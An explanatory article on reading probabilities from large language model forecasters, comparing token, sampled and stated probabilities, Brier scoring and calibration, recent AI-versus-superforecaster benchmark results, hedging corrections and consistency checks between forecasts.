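# Using large language models as oracles for predictions: reading their probabilities, the variance one figure hides, and the overfitting of models trained on their track record

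## What it means to ask a language model for a forecast

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event by weighing news, precedent and argument, whereas statistical forecasting fits a model to past numbers. Few people do it well, and they take days or weeks on a hard question. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, returns an answer in minutes for a few dollars. Many people now use these models as oracles, typing in a question and reading off the percentage. Some also train another model on a record of past answers, hoping it will learn which percentages to trust.

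Asking a language model for a forecast raises three difficulties. The percentage it gives is often not a probability of the event in the sense the reader assumes. Even a good probability leaves out how unsure the forecaster is and how far things could move. And a second-order model, which judges other models' predictions, tends to learn chance patterns in its training sample when few questions with known answers exist. All three are easier to see after following one question from start to finish.

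### One question, start to finish

Metaculus, a website where people and programs compete to forecast public questions, runs FutureEval, a tournament series for AI systems. In spring 2026 one of its questions was whether Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026. Scoring the answers requires a date and written criteria for what counts as a yes, and the question has both. Even so, the organisers had to annul 30 of that season's 327 questions.

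Metaculus enters 65 bots of its own, which share one prompt and differ mainly in the language model they run. Each bot searches the news and adds a summary to the prompt, along with the question, its background, the criteria and today's date. The model then writes how much time remains, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, a scenario that ends in no and one that ends in yes. Its last line must read "Probability: ZZ%", where ZZ is a number.

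That number is the raw output. Everything that happens to it afterwards is processing that somebody chose to add.

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens at each step (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). These are probabilities of text, not of the events it describes. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce a forecast of 52% on one run and 71% on the next.

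For this reason the Metaculus bots answer each question five times and submit an aggregate. Suppose the five runs on the Anthropic question had given 52, 58, 60, 63 and 71% (invented figures). A simple system would submit the median, 60%.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents research the question separately, each deciding what to search for. A supervising language model then reads their reasoning, looks for points on which they disagree and runs more searches to settle them. Its revised forecast replaces the plain average of the agents' forecasts only when it rates the revision as high-confidence. Finally, a fixed correction moves the figure away from 50%, because language models' raw forecasts tended to be too close to it.

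The correction works on a scale called log odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so 60% gives odds of 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.41. On this scale 50% is 0, 90% is 2.20 and 99% is 4.60, with the matching negative values below 50%. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so any multiple of a value on it still converts back to a valid probability. Alur and colleagues multiply by √3, about 1.73. This turns 0.41 into 0.70, so a 60% forecast becomes 67%, and a 90% forecast becomes 98%. They took the constant from earlier published work and did not tune it on their own questions, to avoid fitting it to the benchmark.

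The Anthropic question resolved yes. That makes 67% a better answer than 60%, and scoring rules put a number on how much better.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of questions is the average of these squares, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a rough minimum standard for skill.

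In the example, the corrected 67% scores 0.11 and the uncorrected 60% scores 0.16. If the question had resolved no, the scores would have been 0.45 and 0.36, and the correction would have made the score worse. The correction is based on the assumption that raw figures are too close to 50% on average, which one question cannot confirm or refute.

Squaring the error rewards honesty. Suppose an event really has a 70% chance. A forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying either 90% or 50% raises the expected score to 0.25. The expected score is lowest when the forecast matches the true chance. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

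Brier scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable. A forecaster who only faces questions like whether the sun will rise tomorrow gets a near-perfect score with no skill. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) makes the same point about hit rates. The simplest reference point is the base rate, the share of questions in the set that resolve yes. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compares every model with a dummy forecaster that gives this share as its answer to every question. On the paper's main test set, drawn from the prediction market Polymarket, the dummy scores 0.216, clearly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%.

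The dummy is also perfectly calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated when its probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events it puts at 70% occur. An example with three forecasters shows how little calibration can mean alone. It uses 100 resolved questions, of which 30 came out yes.

Ada says 30% for every question. Ben reads the questions and sorts them into two groups. He says 10% for 60 of them, and 6 of those events happen. He says 60% for the other 40, and 24 of those happen. Cleo sorts the questions as Ben does but exaggerates, saying 5% for the first group and 75% for the second.

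| Forecaster | Figures given | Expected calibration error | Discrimination (AUROC) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 30% always | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 10% or 60% | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Cleo | 5% or 75% | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.16 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups similar forecasts, measures the gap in each group between the average forecast and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Cleo is 5 points off on 60 questions and 15 points off on 40, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09. Ada and Ben have no gaps, so their ECE is 0. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, anyone can push ECE towards zero by stating the overall rate every time, and its value also depends on how the analyst chooses the groups.

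Discrimination is the ability to give higher figures to events that happen than to events that do not. A common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly picked question that resolved yes received a higher figure than a randomly picked question that resolved no, with ties counting half. Ada gives every question the same figure, so she scores 0.50, the same as guessing. Ben and Cleo both score 0.79, because exaggerating the figures does not change their order.

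The Brier score depends on both qualities. Li and colleagues use a standard decomposition of the score into reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 here. Resolution measures how well a forecaster sorts the questions into groups with different outcome rates, and it lowers Ben's and Cleo's scores by 0.06 and Ada's by nothing. Reliability is a penalty for miscalibration, and it adds about 0.01 to Cleo's score and nothing to the others.

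Cleo is miscalibrated but still a much better forecaster than Ada, and her forecasts are easy to correct. With enough resolved questions, somebody could see that events she puts at 75% happen 60% of the time and events she puts at 5% happen 10% of the time, and adjust her figures to match. A function that does this is called a calibrator, and it is the simplest kind of second-order model. A calibrator can't improve Ada's forecasts, because her figures contain no information for it to recover.

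Judging a system's forecasts takes many questions with known answers. Alexander asked a commercial forecasting system how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. After five minutes, and at a cost of $8, it returned 7% with 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a skilled human forecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can score the answer for more than a decade. Until then, any trust in the 7% has to come from how the system did on other questions.

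### Where AI forecasting stands in late 2026

On other questions, these systems have recently begun to do very well. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters, people with a long record of beating other forecasters, still outperformed every language model on their benchmark, ForecastBench. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median, with one from Cassi AI at the top.

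The weak part of that comparison is the human side. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them, a method it concedes gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that models can copy market prices. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasts from one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with the market price. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it runs the superforecasters, but the complaint is fair, since the score of a model that repeats the market price measures the market's accuracy.

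FutureEval is cleaner on both counts. Metaculus gives the same new questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. To score the bots, it divides the probability they gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. If the bots give an event 60%, the professionals give it 70%, and it happens, the bots score −15.4.

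Against the professionals, the bots averaged −20.03 per question in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for summer 2026. On a yes/no question, a gap of 0.26 is about the difference between forecasting 70% and 69.8%. The p-value is 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide in more than nine seasons out of ten. The best individual professionals still have a small edge, since four of the ten beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring by Metaculus's count.

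So near parity is a reasonable description. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with one of the forecasting companies, thinks language models are now close to the best people on social and political questions. A year earlier he had written that they could not compete. Both he and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, mostly discuss specialised systems. Alexander puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind.

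Those systems process the raw forecast heavily before anyone scores it. ForecastBench's tournament allows tools, extra training and combinations of several models. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* overview, most winners aggregate several forecasts, adjust the result for calibration and cap extreme values. The ten-bot team also combines forecasts, taking the median of its members' answers on yes/no questions, and it does worse when many weaker bots are added.

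Alur and colleagues published intermediate scores for the 498 questions of an early ForecastBench set, and these scores show how much the processing contributes to accuracy.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of runs, no search | 0.1230 |
| One run, with search | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs, with search | 0.1140 |
| With the supervising model | 0.1125 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.1110 |
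| Finished system, after the correction | 0.1076 |

The differences are small, and Alur and colleagues themselves call the finished system indistinguishable from the superforecasters. But the order is instructive. A single run falls short of the human line, and averaging and supervision narrow the gap without closing it. The system crosses over at the last step, when it multiplies the log odds by a constant. (The same correction helps the superforecasters too; the system stayed ahead when Alur and colleagues applied it to both.)

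Search can matter far more than this table suggests. On 64 live prediction-market questions, whose answers could not have leaked, the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it. The second score is worse than the score for answering 50% every time.

The simplest way to get a forecast is to ask a model the bare question, without the news, repeated runs and correction that a tournament system uses. Li and colleagues tested this on 3,000 Polymarket questions. On those that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models showed modest skill, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), against 0.216 for a baseline that always gives the base rate. A small open model, Qwen 7B, did worse than the baseline, at 0.234.

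The Claude results may slightly overstate the models' forecasting ability. Li and colleagues treat these questions as beyond the models' training data, but they list a training cutoff of January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6, one of the four models, so its training data may have included some of the answers. Opus 4.1, which had the earliest cutoff and did not have this advantage, scored best of all, which suggests the effect is small. Typing a question into a chat window and taking the first percentage that comes back falls somewhere between this test and the single run with search, and the tournament results describe neither of those setups.

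## Three figures that can be read from a language model: token probability, sampled frequency and stated probability

Anyone who wants a percentage from a language model can get one in three ways, and the results often disagree. Take the question from spring 2026 again: would Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May? (The figures in this example are invented.)

The token probability is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to its next token. The user ends the prompt with an instruction to reply only "Yes" or "No" and reads the probabilities of those two tokens. Suppose "Yes" gets 0.76, "No" gets 0.19, and other openings such as "It" or "Unlikely" share the remaining 0.05. The usual practice is to ignore the other openings and rescale, so the token probability of yes is 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.19) = 0.80. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which tests whether models update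 sensibly on evidence, uses this method for models that answer without reasoning first. Many users can't use it, because the companies that run closed models show probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, or for none. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports that in mid-2025 ChatGPT's API showed at most five and Gemini's showed none.

The sampled frequency is the share of yes answers when a user asks the model the same yes/no question many times. Measuring it requires no special access. If seven of ten answers are yes, the sampled frequency is 70%. Ten runs give a rough estimate. When the model's underlying rate is 80%, the sampled frequency is typically off by about 13 points, since √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10) ≈ 0.13. With a hundred runs, the typical error is 4 points.

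Sampled frequency also depends on a setting called temperature, T. Before drawing each token, the software raises the token probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. T = 0.5 squares them, so 0.80 for yes and 0.20 for no become 0.64 and 0.04, and after rescaling the model answers yes about 94% of the time. Sampled frequency therefore estimates token probability only at T = 1.

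The stated probability is the number the model writes when the prompt asks for one, as in "Probability: 60%". Software then extracts the number from the reply. *From Prompts to Posteriors* uses stated probabilities for reasoning models, and enters 50% when the reply doesn't fit the expected format, which happens in fewer than one in a thousand replies. The Metaculus bots and the Bridgewater agents also give stated probabilities. The median of a bot's five numbers is still a stated probability, because it doesn't count how often the model answered yes.

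For the same question, the model's token probability is 80%, its sampled frequency is 70% and its stated probability is 60%. The gap between 80% and 70% is due to chance and would close with more runs, but the gap between 80% and 60% would remain.

### A coin that lands heads 60% of the time

An example from *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026), a position paper that first appeared in 2025, shows where such a gap can come from. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and we give a model three different tasks.

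Given the start of a story, "She tossed the coin and it landed on", a good model of text assigns each next word a probability matching how often people write it there. People may well write "heads" more often than coins land heads, and Wagner and Abend cite evidence that models lean towards heads even with a prompt that describes the coin as fair. If writers choose "heads" in 80 of every 100 such sentences, the correct token probability for "heads" is 80%, even if the coin lands heads only half the time.

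Suppose the prompt asks the model to call the next toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and its training rewarded correct calls. If the model answers heads with probability q, its chance of being right is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q. That is 52% if the model matches the coin by answering heads 60% of the time, and 60% if it always answers heads. The ideal token probability for heads is therefore 100%.

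If the prompt asks how likely heads is, the ideal answer is 60%. Because the Brier score rewards an honest figure, aiming for accuracy and being honest now lead to the same answer.

### Why token probabilities are not forecasts

Wagner and Abend start with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Its probabilities then estimate how often people write something. They would match how often things happen only if the text reported events faithfully and in proportion to their frequency. But writers mention unusual things more often than obvious ones, so models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because few people bother to write that a banana is yellow. People also write down false beliefs. In a 2022 survey, about 10% of American adults thought the Earth was flat, and a model that reproduced that spread of beliefs would say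 the Earth is flat in one conversation out of ten.

The probability of an event is also split across its phrasings, such as "Heads", "it landed on heads" and "heads again", and these shares have to be added up. That is feasible for a coin, though it is unclear how to count "probably heads". For yes/no forecasts, this problem matters less than the bias in what people report, because a strict instruction to reply "Yes" or "No" removes most of the variation in phrasing but leaves the bias.

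After pretraining, companies train the model further on examples of helpful responses, and then with rewards for responses that people or automatic checks prefer. Each reward is for a single response, not a spread of responses, so the model gets the most reward by always giving the response that scores best on average. In practice, developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier version, so it shifts only part of the way towards that behaviour.

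How far training moves the token probability depends on the size of the penalty. At the optimum, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a model that starts at 60% heads earns 1 for a correct call, so that heads earns 0.6 on average and tails 0.4. With β = 0.5, the odds of heads rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e^0.4 ≈ 2.2, or a token probability of 69%. With β = 0.1, they rise to 1.5 × e² ≈ 11.1, or 92%. Someone who reads 92% off the finished model can't recover the original 60% without knowing the training settings, and real rewards are far messier than this one.

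Wagner and Abend find the same mix-up in research on grammar. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often writers continue that way. When the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next, the model should answer "are" with a probability close to 1. Hu and Levy (2023) expected a perfect model to give identical probabilities in both cases. Wagner and Abend reply that these are different tasks, so a difference between the probabilities is not a defect in the model.

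The probability that a model gives a particular answer about an unknown outcome can be read as the probability of that outcome only if the model's internal estimate is correct and the model picks its answers at random in proportion to that estimate. A forecaster who wants to be right would instead always give the most likely answer. Asking the model to state the probability removes the second condition, because the accurate answer is then the estimate itself, but the estimate must still be correct.

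*Express Your Doubts* calls the explicit report of a probability "the only theoretically sound method" in its abstract on the site of ICML, a machine-learning conference. The May 2026 preprint calls it "a theoretically sound method" and makes an exception for a separate probability estimator trained for the purpose. The weaker claim is much easier to defend, because a model fitted to enough resolved questions can learn to turn almost any informative signal, even a distorted one, into a probability.

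Gao, Myers and colleagues warned doctors in a 2024 workshop paper, *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models*, that next-word probability is not the probability that a patient has a disease before testing. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal and colleagues (2026) found that the probabilities implied by models' continuations of a text often differ from the known true values, and that irrelevant details, such as earlier independent events, shift them.

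Many studies find that a model's token probabilities are higher than the rate at which its answers are right, and call the model overconfident. Wagner and Abend call this a category error, because a model that has learned to give its best guess should give that guess with high probability, however uncertain the guess is. Their argument explains well why token probabilities exceed accuracy, but it explains little about the size of the gap, which depends on the training details above.

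### Counting answers inherits the problem

Repeated samples from a language model all draw from the same probabilities, so they are not equivalent to a poll of independent forecasters. At a temperature of 1, the sampled frequency of a one-word answer converges on its token probability. A model that has learned to give its best guess will give that guess nearly every time, so a hundred runs that all answer yes may reflect an estimate of 99% or of 55%.

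Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flipping Against All Odds* that when a model reasons before it answers, the token probability is conditional on one chain of reasoning, which has usually already settled on an answer. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, found that on forecasting questions this pushes the probability of the yes/no token towards 0 or 1. For Llama-3.3-70B, the expected calibration error was 0.265 for the token probability and 0.119 for the stated probability. Sampled frequency averages over many chains of reasoning, but each chain still ends in a best guess, so a model that concludes "slightly more likely than not" ten times will answer yes ten times.

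Xiao and colleagues tested whether models can sample in proportion to a known probability. They asked four models for a 0 or a 1, stating the probability of a 1 in the prompt, for 101 values from 0 to 100% and 100 runs at each value. With 100 draws, a perfect random source would miss the stated probability by about 3 points on average. The models missed by about 20 points, averaged over four ways of phrasing the request. Llama-3.1-70B missed by 25 points when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, and by 12 when it gave both probabilities. The same model was good at judging whether a computer-generated sample came from a coin with a given bias, but it often failed to match its own samples to the coin it had been told to imitate, because they contained too many 1s.

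The order of the options can also affect which one a model picks. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), models asked to pick at random from "left", "right", "up", "down" and "fire" favoured "up", but when the researchers listed "up" and "down" first, the models favoured "left" and "right". Repeated sampling can also produce very few distinct answers. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B gave only 2 different answers when asked 300 times to name one travel destination, but listed 35 destinations when asked once for a whole distribution.

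The closest evidence for forecasting comes from *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes the benchmark Prophet Arena. The paper asked five models for stated probabilities on prediction-market questions, and separately asked each model ten times for a yes or no. The stated probabilities had Brier scores between 0.165 and 0.196. The share of yes answers did worse for every model, with scores between 0.231 and 0.267, near the no-skill score of 0.25.

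*LLM-as-a-Prophet* attributes the gap in Brier score to the coarse scale, since ten runs can only give multiples of 10%. But if the answers were independent random draws from the stated probability p, ten runs would add p(1 − p)/10 to the expected Brier score, which is at most 0.025. The actual gaps run from 0.052 to 0.074, so something else accounts for most of them. The obvious candidate is that the models give the likelier answer more often than p implies. The comparison also favours stated figures because the benchmark's prompts normally include market prices, which a model can copy as a percentage but not as a yes-or-no answer. The result for calibration alone is mixed, since the share of yes answers had the lower calibration error for two of the five models.

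### Dice, coins and playing cards

A forecast has no known true probability to compare a model's token probabilities with, so Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, used games of chance. They gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts, such as flipping a coin, rolling a die, picking a playing card or picking a Shakespeare play. Each prompt ended with an instruction to respond only with the result, so that written reasoning could not affect the token probabilities. A second version of each prompt said that the draw should be fair or random. They ran every version five times per model and averaged the probability of the answer given.

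Every answer was a possible outcome (no model gave 7 for a die roll, for example), but the probabilities did not always match those of a fair draw. The table shows six of the ten cases, all from prompts that explicitly asked for a fair or random draw.

| Prompt | True probability of any one answer | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Roll a die | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
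| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Pick a playing card | 0.019 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| Spin a roulette wheel | 0.026 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Both models chose heads on all ten coin flips and 4 on all ten die rolls. Asking for fairness did not always help, as it cut DeepSeek-Chat's probability for its chosen Shakespeare play from 0.98 to 0.40 but raised the probability for its die roll from 0.30 to 0.59. Both models could state the correct distribution when asked about the games.

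Because the models could state the right probabilities, ignorance can't explain their wrong token probabilities. The prompts also asked for a random outcome, so the models should have answered in proportion to the odds, but they didn't. Wagner and Abend's point about rewards for the best guess would predict this problem on a forecasting prompt. These prompts had no best guess to prefer, yet the probabilities were still too concentrated, which suggests that habits learned from text and training affect much more than questions with a right answer. Five runs of two models from 2025 is a small sample, but the errors are large enough to show up in it.

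### Objections

An obvious objection to Wagner and Abend is that a stated 60% is also text. The model picks "6" and "0" the same way it picks "Yes", from probabilities shaped by the same corpus and rewards. The objection applies to their claim that asking for the probability removes the conflict between estimating and answering.

Training can make a stated probability accurate if it scores the number with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. The best single response is then the true probability, and it does no harm if the model gives that answer every time. If training instead rewards whatever raters like, raters who prefer confident numbers will teach the model to write 90%. The text a model learns from can also bias the numbers it states, since people write 90% far more often than 87%. Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but they argue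 that better training can fix this without changing the goal, whereas token probabilities have the wrong goal to begin with. This is a sound reason to prefer research on stated probabilities, but it gives no reason to trust the number that a particular model states today.

A related complaint is that stated figures cluster on a few values. When labelling a standard set of film-review sentences as positive or negative, Qwen3-32B gave only eight different confidence levels, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) report this in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, and saw the same pattern on four datasets and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Clustering leaves users few places to set a cutoff. Discarding the least confident 23.6% of Qwen's labels gave 97.9% accuracy, and the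 next possible cutoff, which raised accuracy above 98%, discarded 39.7%.

Stated probabilities still cluster on a few values when a model reasons before answering. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) asked models how likely a statement about an everyday scene was, and measured the entropy of the first digit of the reply. In two OpenAI models that reasoned first, it was 0.90 and 0.68 bits, less than the 1 bit of a fair choice between two digits. Asking for five candidate probabilities with weights, and taking their weighted average, reduced the share of answers at the extreme ends of the scale in all 15 model set-ups, by 7 to 39 percentage points. In most of them it also made the models respond less to new information. These results don't contradict the premises about token probabilities, but they make the conclusion less useful, since a correct method that returns 95% for half of all cases can't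 rank those cases.

Merdjanovska and colleagues refine a model's stated figure with a method called verbalization logprobs, which uses the token probabilities of the figure's digits. This is in tension with the subtitle of Wagner and Abend's paper, which holds that probabilistic modelling of the world should not be based on token probabilities. Suppose a model writes 65. Its probabilities for the tens digit were 0.2 for 5, 0.5 for 6 and 0.3 for 7, so the weighted average is 50 × 0.2 + 60 × 0.5 + 70 × 0.3 = 61. Its probabilities for the units digit were 0.4 for 0 and 0.6 for 5, so the weighted average is 3. The refined figure is 64. The units digit should have a separate distribution for each possible tens digit, but interfaces show only the distribution that follows the 6 the model wrote. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept this approximation because the tens digit contributes most of the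 sum.

Across the four datasets, this raised the number of distinct values from at most 12 to between 630 and 2,227 at no extra cost. To reach 98% accuracy on the film reviews, a user had to discard 28.1% of the labels instead of 39.7%. Other gains were modest. The main measure, the average accuracy of the remaining answers as a user discards more and more of the least confident ones, rose from 0.713 for plain stated figures to 0.736. The token probability of the label itself scored 0.723. Expected calibration error fell only from 0.235 to 0.234. The method therefore helps to rank answers but barely improves calibration. The tests used classification tasks, so the gains may not carry over to forecasts.

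This qualifies Wagner and Abend's claim without refuting it. Their premises concern token probabilities over outcomes, such as "Yes" and "No", whereas here the tokens are digits of the probability that the model states for the event. The advice to ignore token probabilities altogether is therefore too broad.

The last objection is that token probabilities are sometimes more accurate than stated ones. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* cites work by Gu and colleagues (2024) that found this on health questions, especially for smaller models. Other studies found the reverse. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows why such comparisons are hard to settle. Kim and Kang tested all 20 combinations of five open models and four sets of factual questions. They held fixed each answer, the model's stated confidence in it, and whether it was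 right, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they read its token probability.

For the same answers, the average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which also asked for a confidence figure. The token score's AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while the stated figure's stayed at 0.702. The gap in calibration error between the token score and the stated figure changed by 0.287 on average, about as much as the size of the gap itself (0.304). The better signal switched in 8 of the 20 combinations, whether Kim and Kang judged by calibration or by discrimination. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction, and moving the point where the answer begins made little difference.

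Although token probabilities describe wording, they also contain information about what is true. In these tests they discriminated better than stated probabilities and had lower calibration error on average, so they might be a useful input for anyone with a stock of resolved questions. But a token probability can move from 15% to 73% when the lead-in changes, so the raw figure needs a correction learned from outcomes, under the same prompt, before it can be read as the probability that the answer is right. Kim and Kang's models had at most 72 billion parameters and answered factual questions, so the comparison may differ for the largest models and for forecasts.

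Stated confidence was also sensitive to the form of the answer. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves, replacing one correct form of a trivia answer with a more standard one raised the stated confidence by 0.114. Replacing another model's wrong answer with the correct one raised it by only 0.056.

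## Why stated probabilities are unreliable

Asking a model to state a probability at least poses the right question, but the answer may be too close to 50% or too far from it, contradict the model's other answers, change with the wording or between runs, or lean towards yes. Training can reduce some of these errors, though the improvement does not always carry over to new kinds of question.

### Too cautious or too bold

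Studies disagree about the direction of the error. Bridgewater's team found that models' figures stay too close to 50%. According to Alur and colleagues, a model will often put 60% on an event whose true chance is 85%. They suspect that training on human ratings causes this, and they found that rewording the prompt did little to fix it. Dai and colleagues instead found overconfidence, with figures that are too extreme.

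Alur and colleagues give two examples of hedging by o3, the OpenAI model inside their system. One question asked whether an index of American corporate bonds would rise over a month. The model put the historical frequency at about 61%, started from 62% and lowered its answer to 60%. The index rose, but a single rise can't show that 60% was too low, and 60% is close to the historical frequency. The second is a better example of hedging. César Cielo's swimming record had stood for 14 years, and the model calculated a better than 99% chance that it would survive any given week. It still cut its answer from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. This hedging worsens the Brier score by less than 0.001.

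Better evidence is that moving the system's figures away from 50% improved its score. But the same correction also improved the superforecasters' medians, so the improvement may not be due to training on ratings of chatbot answers. The best multiplier for the log odds of those medians was 1.72, almost exactly the √3 that Bridgewater used.

Averaging is a more likely cause. Suppose two runs each start from 50% and find a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3 ≈ 5.4, and get 84%, but the average of the two runs is still 70%. Multiplying the average's log odds by √3 (about 1.73) gives 81%, which closes most of the gap. The best multiplier for Bridgewater's own system was higher, at 2.27, so the models themselves may also hedge.

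Dai and colleagues asked seven models, without search, for a single answer to each of 1,614 questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The models' Brier scores ranged from 0.146 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.185 for Qwen3-8B. Because 83% of the questions resolved no, answering 17% every time would have scored 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.141, better than all seven models. Li and colleagues cite a similar result from Nel (2025), who found frontier models overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi.

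Lack of search can explain much of this. A model without news has to forecast from old knowledge, and it will be overconfident unless it allows for what has changed since. Without search, Bridgewater's own system did worse on live questions than a constant 50%. A system can do that badly only if its figures are far from 50% and often on the wrong side, although the system's built-in correction would have made this worse. When Dai and colleagues averaged ten runs of Llama-3.3-70B, its calibration error fell only from 0.119 to 0.099, presumably because runs without search have no separate evidence to pool.

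In a later Bridgewater paper, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied the same √3 correction to single runs of GPT-5.1 with search, without averaging, on newer ForecastBench questions. The Brier score got worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. This fits the idea that much of the hedging comes from averaging, but the model and the questions had also changed, and none of these studies varied one factor at a time.

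Whether a model looks overconfident or underconfident also depends on the questions. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports that four AI agents were all underconfident about their favoured result across 104 matches. But favourites did better at that tournament than the betting odds implied, so well-judged forecasts would have looked underconfident too. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), another benchmark, found no consistent bias. A fixed correction that moves forecasts away from 50% may therefore work only for one particular set-up, and applying it to single answers made without search will probably make them worse.

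### Forecasts that contradict one another

Nobody can yet tell whether a forecast for 2040 is accurate, but contradictions between forecasts can be detected immediately. Yuan and colleagues test for three kinds.

- **Negation:** the probabilities that an event will happen and that it won't must add up to 100%.
- **Partition:** if exactly one of several outcomes must occur, such as one candidate winning an election, their probabilities must add up to 100%.
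- **Monotonicity:** a broader event can't be less likely than a narrower one that it includes. A treaty signed by May is also signed by August, so the August deadline can't have the lower probability.

Anyone who bets on probabilities that break the negation rule can be led into a certain loss. Suppose a model puts 60% on Anthropic being a designated supply chain risk on 1 May and, in a separate conversation, 52% on it not being one. A trader who trusted both figures would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the answer is yes and 52 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is no. The two tickets cost $1.12 and exactly one of them pays out, so the trader loses 12 cents either way. If the figures had added up to 88%, the trader would lose 12 cents by selling both tickets. In both cases, at least one figure is wrong, and the two errors total at least 12 percentage points.

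Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, score this bet by the profit somebody could lock in against a market maker whose prices shift as people trade. The pair 60% and 52% scores about 0.015, and they count 0.01 or more as a failure. The same gap scores higher near 0% or 100%. By their formula, 89% and 1% score 0.057, while 50% and 60% score 0.010, although both sums are ten points away from 100%.

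Older models usually gave a claim and its negation probabilities that did not add up to 100%. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, asked GPT-4o for the probabilities of 100 uncertain claims and their negations. The sum was off by more than 5 points for 82 of the pairs and by more than 10 points for 59, even though each probability was the average of five answers.

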